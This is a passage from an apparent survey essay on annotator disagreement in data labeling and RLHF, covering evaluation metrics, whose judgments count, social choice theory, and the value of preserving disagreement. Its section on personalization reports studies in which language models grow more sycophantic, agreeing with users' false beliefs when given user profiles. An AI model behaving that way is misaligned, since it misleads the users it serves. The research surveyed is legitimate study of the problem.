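| Recruitment | Sample the relevant population, recruit many people, and cap the number of labels per person | Unrepresentative crowdworkers, chance error, and dominance by a few annotators |
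| Task design | Explain what the labels are for, and offer an "unsure" option and space for comments | Missing context, and answers that fit none of the labels |
| Documentation | Publish individual labels, the number of items per annotator, and the rules for selecting and filtering annotators | Later users cannot tell whose opinions the data contains |
| Training | Fit the model to the label distribution | Models that are too confident about divisive items |
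| Evaluation | Compare predictions with the label distribution or with individual annotators | Scores that reward only the majority's answer |

Fleisig and coauthors also suggest recruiting extra people from groups that a random sample would mostly miss, and giving items to annotators with relevant expertise. A developer who recruits extra people from a group but also wants to know what the whole population thinks must weight the answers. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members find a post offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall share is 27%, but an unweighted sample with equal numbers from inside and outside the group would show 55%.

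"The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift" (2024) acknowledges that asking minorities to label more material about themselves can burden them, especially if the resulting system serves them no better than before. Detailed records also threaten privacy, because a published profile can identify an annotator even without a name. Most of the profiles in Fleisig's 2023 toxicity data could identify someone this way. Possible remedies include methods that learn from fewer labels, privacy-preserving training, and community control over data, as in the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty.

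The third drawback is that caps, practice rounds and consultation with communities all slow down researchers, who are under pressure to collect data quickly. The paper proposes making participation easier and pressing institutions to reward slower work, but an individual developer with a deadline can't do much about that. Some of the other recommendations, such as keeping the individual labels and recording who was filtered out, take almost no extra work. If dataset publishers had done both, more researchers could have studied spam.

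### Scoring a model against a divided crowd

Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment offensive and 40% do not. As with reward models, training on the majority label pushes the predicted probability of "offensive" toward 100%, while training on the label distribution pulls it toward 60%. Xu and Jurgens report that some recent systems use a loss with two parts, one penalizing wrong predictions of individual annotators' labels and the other penalizing a wrong overall distribution.

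The choice matters for evaluation too. Say one model puts the probability of "offensive" at 99% and another at 60%. Both match the majority label, so both count as correct. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, one of the measures that the 2024 paper recommends, tells them apart. It compares the human share p of each label with the model's prediction q and adds up p × ln(p/q). For the first model this gives

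0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18

in units called nats. For the second model it is 0. The first model's penalty comes from the second term, because it gave a probability of only 1% to an opinion that 40% of people held.

Researchers disagree about which measure is best. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of a contest for systems that learn from disagreement. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the human labels. A perfect prediction for the comment above would score 0.67. A model that wrongly predicted 60/40 for a comment that everyone found offensive would score 0.51, which is better because lower scores are better. The KL divergence avoids this problem but is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the first model had predicted 99.9% instead of 99%, its divergence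 would have risen from 1.18 to 2.09.

The organizers switched to simpler distances. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the human and predicted shares, and gives 0.78 for a prediction of 99% and 0.80 for 99.9%. For rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, the distance is 1 for a prediction of 2 and 5 for a prediction of 6.

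Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. They could predict the label distribution, each annotator's label, or both. The three best teams predicted each annotator's label first, then combined these into a distribution. On sarcasm, the winning distributions were off by 0.75 points on average, compared with 1.17 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution.

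Predicting individuals' labels was harder on some datasets than on others. For irony, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, while always guessing the most common label got 31.6% wrong. The best systems did much better on paraphrases and inference, but those datasets had only four annotators, and the leading teams there also used the annotators' written explanations. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not test whether a system can predict labels from new annotators, which most applications would require.

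Even a perfect prediction of the label distribution does not determine what a system should do. A moderator has to delete the 60/40 comment or leave it up, and a chatbot usually gives one answer. If both models above delete any comment they rate as probably offensive, both will delete this one, and the KL divergence does not measure whether that was right. Fleisig and colleagues identified this gap in 2024, when the only common way to grade a single output was to compare it with the aggregated label.

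*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of tests for whether a model recognizes when an input allows several answers and why, predicts those answers and how common they are, includes minority views, and conveys all this without overwhelming the user. A good response depends on why people disagree. If a comment is ambiguous, a chatbot could ask what the writer meant, but if people understand the comment and still disagree, the chatbot could describe both views. A model that perfectly predicts a 60/40 split may be unable to tell these cases apart.

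Khurana and colleagues looked for such tests in 64 papers. Most measured how accurately models predict people's judgments, only one directly tested whether a model could recognize the reasons for disagreement, and none studied how to present disagreement to users. The search was not exhaustive and a single author classified each paper, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact counts. Measures such as the KL divergence also do not apply directly to free text. Researchers instead use other language models to check whether an answer covers the expected views or to pick the better of two answers, but these models have their own biases. For example, they tend to rate longer answers higher.

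### The annotators whom models predict worst

A model can have a good average score and still predict dissenters' ratings poorly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets to see whose ratings they predict badly. The algorithms used people's earlier ratings and no demographics. For each annotator, the researchers calculated how often other people rated the same texts differently, and compared this with the algorithms' error on that annotator's held-out ratings.

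The models' error was higher for annotators who disagreed more with others. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. If a model's typical error on a 0 to 100 scale were 20 points for an average annotator, it would be about 25 for someone who disagreed one standard deviation more. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms and when they varied the mix of datasets.

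Some of this is unsurprising, since such algorithms typically fill in a person's missing ratings partly from other people's. The study also can't separate dissent from bad data. Someone who clicks at random often disagrees with others and is impossible to predict, so spam in the datasets would produce the same pattern. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove invalid ratings, and the 2025 experiments on spam suggest that such ratings are difficult to remove.

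Within each dataset, the algorithms were not measurably better at predicting the annotators who had supplied more ratings. This compares different people, so it does not show whether predictions for a particular dissenter would improve if that person rated more texts.

Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset creators who want accurate models to focus on guidelines that increase agreement. They acknowledge that they never changed any guidelines to test this advice. The goal is also a problem, because if a developer told annotators to answer "No" to everything, they would agree completely and the model's error would fall to zero, but the labels would no longer reflect anyone's opinion.

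Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a milder case in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programs by type of violence and worked hard to get their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of home-video mishaps, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have grouped the two shows together, so a model trained on those labels could have predicted the annotators' judgments very well while being very bad at predicting the public's.

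Fleisig and colleagues agree with Chew and colleagues that developers should revise confusing instructions when disagreement reveals them. Chew and colleagues suggest deciding how far to go by looking at the source of the disagreement. If most of it comes from particular items that confuse everyone, a developer should clarify the items and the instructions. If it comes from stable differences between annotators, the developer should keep it and collect more information about those annotators. A small pilot in which people label some items twice and explain their answers could give a first indication of the source. Where people understand the question and still disagree, stricter rules would lower a model's measured error without making it better at predicting what those people think.

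## Whose judgments should count

Fleisig and colleagues argue that developers decide whose judgments count whenever they merge labels, usually without saying so. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system often gives one output that affects everyone.
2. When people disagree, a single output favors some of them over others.
3. A majority vote is one way to choose whom to favor, even if nobody describes it as a choice.
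4. Developers should therefore state whose judgments they count, so that others can challenge the decision.

This argument applies best to content moderation, because a deleted comment disappears for everyone. A chatbot can give two users different answers, so it doesn't always have to choose between their views. Some split votes also don't set one group's interests against another's. When doctors disagree about whether a patient has ischemia, for example, the correct diagnosis doesn't favor some doctors over others.

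Using a majority vote is a choice. It gives every annotator equal weight, regardless of how much they know about the subject or how much the decision affects them. A developer could instead weight annotators differently, or require two-thirds of the votes to delete a comment. When researchers count votes without defining hate speech, they leave the definition to whoever signed up for the task.

Majority vote can still be a reasonable choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls it the default way to settle disagreements, and notes that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result when they vote on many issues and can win some of them. But members of a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators may lose every vote about posts that attack their group.

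Stating the rule makes it easier to challenge, if developers also reveal enough for others to check it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis by Chalkidis (2025), who found that developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders can't object to an unrepresentative panel if they don't know who was on it. A public rule can still be unfair, and the argument so far doesn't establish which rule to adopt.

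### Votes, knowledge and authority

Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic", where every annotator's judgment counts equally, to "expert-driven", where only some people's judgments count. A developer who needs labels for medical advice should ask people with medical training, while a community that sets its own rules should hear all its members.

Hate speech is a harder case. In the earlier example, 90% of the target group but only 27% of the whole population find the post offensive, so it would stay up if everyone counted equally. If the developer gives the target group half of the total weight, the figure rises to 55% and the post comes down. The 55% figure would be an error in a survey of public opinion, but a moderation policy could use this weighting deliberately to listen more to the people under attack.

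There are two reasons to listen more to members of the target group. They may know more about the insult, and they bear the harm. Fleisig and colleagues mention both, but only knowledge has an obvious place on a range that ends in "expert-driven." Someone can have the knowledge without bearing the harm, as when a linguist who studies extremist slang recognizes more coded insults than most members of the target group.

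Coyne separates these reasons by distinguishing three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to review. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public that acts like a small legislature. The role determines how developers may treat dissenters. Developers can overrule annotators who only stand in for them, but removing dissenters from a panel meant to represent the public defeats its purpose.

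The 2024 range leaves out annotators who merely stand in for the developers. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with the researchers' labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Yet they told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. Coyne suspects that unclear instructions like these help explain why annotators often disagree.

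Coyne recommends a separate labeling process for each kind of question:

| Question | Recommended role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extend the developers' judgment | There is no correct answer, and the company has an interest in how its product talks |
| Is this advice about a medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | There is a correct answer, and developers are no better placed to know it |
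| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | The answer depends on the community's standards |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | The decision affects the public, which should have a say |

Coyne's view supports Fleisig and colleagues' demand for explicit choices and makes it more specific, since Coyne wants several rules within one chatbot. Coyne also gives weight to the company's property rights, which Fleisig and colleagues don't consider. Giving those rights weight seems reasonable for tone, but less so for questions that affect people who never chose the product.

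In the election example, Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, so a representative panel could vote to withhold a true answer. The panel also has authority only while the company consents, and the company could presumably withdraw its consent when it dislikes a decision. Coyne does warn that companies may advertise public input while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for harm than they are.

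### Limits on acceptable answers

Once developers have decided whose judgments they want, they have to tell annotators whether to give their own opinion or apply a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. A researcher who studies how opinions about hate speech differ needs descriptive annotation, which works like a survey of annotators' beliefs. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, in which all annotators apply one belief that the developer writes into the guidelines.

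Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. Another group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. A control group had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition. Its agreement was 0.15, so asking for an objective judgment without detailed rules did not raise agreement. The high agreement in the second group shows that people can apply the same guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech correctly.

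As Röttger and colleagues point out, written guidelines at least let people see and dispute where a company draws the line, but only if the company publishes them. They mention that Facebook's moderators used 300 pages of guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in March 2021.

Most tasks mix the two approaches. Guidelines never cover every case, so annotators who apply them still use their own judgment. Even surveys of opinion exclude some answers. For the painted bird, Fleisig and colleagues would accept "bird" or "painting" but not "cat", and they want developers to state such limits in advance.

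For hate speech, people disagree about what limits to set on whose judgments count. Suppose an annotator understands that a post contains a slur but marks it harmless because they think the group deserves it. Checks for spam or carelessness wouldn't remove this label, because the annotator means it and would probably give it again next week. Whether it should count is a moral question, and a developer who sets no limit answers it by counting the label like any other.

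### Personalized and richer outputs

Fleisig and colleagues argue that developers cannot avoid these choices by giving each user a different answer, because they must still decide when personalization is appropriate. A chatbot can usefully fit a scientific explanation to a student's level, but it spreads misinformation if it fits its answers to a user's false beliefs. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, similarly distinguish preferences that developers can personalize from judgments that must apply to all users.

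Many disagreements, such as those over length that were common in "Diverging Preferences", can safely be handled by personalizing answers to each user. The difficult cases often involve someone outside the conversation. If a user asks for a demeaning joke about an ethnic group, a personalized answer may please the user, but the people the joke is about have no say in it.

Recent experiments support the worry about false beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 language models by placing a profile of the user just before a question. All 14 became more likely to agree with the user when they should not. The effect seems to come from the personal content, since adding other text of similar form did not generally cause it.

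Personalization does not always cause this harm, however. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personalization generally made them more validating and deferential. But when the models' role was to advise, it made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement, but that information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. Developers therefore have to test each use of personalization separately.

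Some disagreements disappear when annotators have more answers to choose from. In an example from the 2024 paper, one annotator wants a concise answer and another wants one that does not discriminate. They choose differently between a concise but discriminatory answer and a long but fair one, but a concise and fair answer would satisfy both. To find it, a developer needs to know why each annotator made their choice, which a comparison alone does not show. Xu and colleagues recommend also collecting ratings, corrections and descriptions, which could help explain the choices.

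This approach fails when people want opposite things. If one person wants the chatbot to follow an instruction and another wants it to refuse, no answer can fully satisfy both.

### RLHF as an election

Social choice theory studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, as in an election. Dai and Fleisig apply it to RLHF, where annotators resemble voters and possible answers resemble candidates. The comparison is imperfect:

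| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | Every possible prompt and answer, of which annotators see a sample |
| Voters | A fixed electorate whose members, in theory, often rank every candidate | Annotators, not always representative, who each compare a few answers |
| Result | One or more winners | A reward model that can score any answer, including new ones |

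To connect the two settings, Dai and Fleisig describe each answer by a list of numbers, a, for features such as length or politeness. Annotator i has a list of weights, θ_i, one for each feature, and values the answer at θ_i · a, the sum of each feature times its weight. A voting rule is a function f that scores every possible answer on behalf of the whole population. Dai and Fleisig propose three ways to judge such a rule.

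The usual one is generalization, meaning how well the rule predicts preferences about new answers. They think RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on this, which makes sense only if annotators broadly agree.

Another approach is to ask whether the rule satisfies axioms, which are properties a fair rule should have even when there is no correct answer. Unanimity, for instance, requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. In elections, Condorcet consistency requires that a candidate win if they beat every other candidate in head-to-head majority votes.

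Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency for RLHF replaces the majority with an average. Suppose two people value A one point above B, and a third values A five points below B. The majority prefers A, but the average difference is −1, so the new axiom favors B. One person with a strong preference outweighs two with weak ones. That may be fairer, but it is a different principle from majority rule, although Dai and Fleisig say that the average captures the idea of majority preference.

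Standard RLHF can also depart from the majority's preference. Dai and Fleisig cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) that RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, which scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone compares every pair. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But B gets 40% of the votes against A and all of the votes against C, so it averages 70%, while A averages 60%. A reward model trained on all the votes would therefore rank B first. If the developer kept only the majority label for each pair, A would rank first.

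According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count always follows a unanimous preference but can go against a majority's. Fleisig and colleagues' point about majority votes therefore applies here too. A developer who keeps all the labels is also using a voting rule, perhaps without knowing which one.

Dai and Fleisig also recommend measuring distortion, the benefit lost because a rule uses only votes and not how much people care. Suppose 60 people value answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while 40 people value A at 0 and B at 1. A majority prefers A, but A's average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for B.

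A year later, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) carried out such an analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case. They assume people choose somewhat randomly, following the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. Because of this randomness, the votes partly reflect how strong people's preferences are. At β = 5, the 60 people above would choose A only 62% of the time and the other 40 would almost always choose B, so A would get 38% of the votes.

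However, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) for some populations. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. RLHF does worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they normally do. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, keeps distortion near β/2. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much today's chatbots lose. A system with a high average can also serve a minority badly.

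Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice theory, proves that with three or more options, no method of ranking them can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. Mishra applied this and a related theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). Dai and Fleisig answer that the conditions worth having depend on the decision, so a developer can give up those that matter least. This is a good reply to the claim that such theorems make public input impossible, but it means developers also have to explain how they chose which conditions to give up.

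Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern for RLHF, because there are so many possible answers and the result is a score. It matters more for leaderboards, where users compare anonymous chatbots and the site ranks them. In experiments in Fleisig's dissertation, using over 100,000 votes from the leaderboard LMArena, a combination of tricks such as adding copies of other models raised one model by as many as 45 places. This does not show that RLHF is equally easy to manipulate, because a leaderboard ranks a fixed list of candidates.

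### Reasons to preserve disagreement

These methods deal with conflicting preferences but don't explain which conflicts are worth keeping in the data. Fazelpour and Fleisher address this in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025). Like Fleisig and colleagues, they object that votes and averages suppress minority viewpoints. But they value disagreement largely because it can improve what a group knows, so not every minority position deserves a place. They also distinguish membership in a demographic group from having a standpoint, which is an understanding that comes from reflecting on one's social position.

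For the same reason, they prefer discussion to isolated votes. If one of five annotators recognized a coded insult and explained it, the other four might raise their ratings. That would remove the disagreement and produce better labels than the original five. But a lone dissenter may instead give in to social pressure, so a developer should also record the ratings from before the discussion.

Xu and colleagues go further than the 2024 paper. They say researchers first treated human label variation as noise, then as a signal that could improve models, and they argue that preserving it should now be a *Selbstzweck*, Kant's term for an end in itself. They argue this because people now use language models for personal and political questions, citing a finding that about 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI to inform their vote. A model that reflects only one set of values could influence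 many people who don't share them.

This is a strong reason to care about pluralism, but a weaker reason to preserve every difference between labels. In the example of the coded insult, nobody loses anything of value when the annotators agree. Xu and colleagues exclude errors, so they still need limits on acceptable answers. In one of their examples, 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from the claim that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said yes, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. "Generally" allows for exceptions, so the neutral answer is reasonable, but the contradiction is hard to defend. Even if variation is an end in itself, Xu and colleagues still have to decide whether to keep that last label.

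In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question whether labels express views at all. Decades of survey research show that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100. One of their two datasets was PluriHarms, whose prompts are mostly borderline, so some verdicts would probably have changed whichever annotators they removed. Still, the results show that the choice of which annotators to exclude can matter as much as the method of counting votes.

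Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Consistent labels aren't enough to show this, because one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and a developer might personalize the chatbot for each of them when the real problem was an unclear question.
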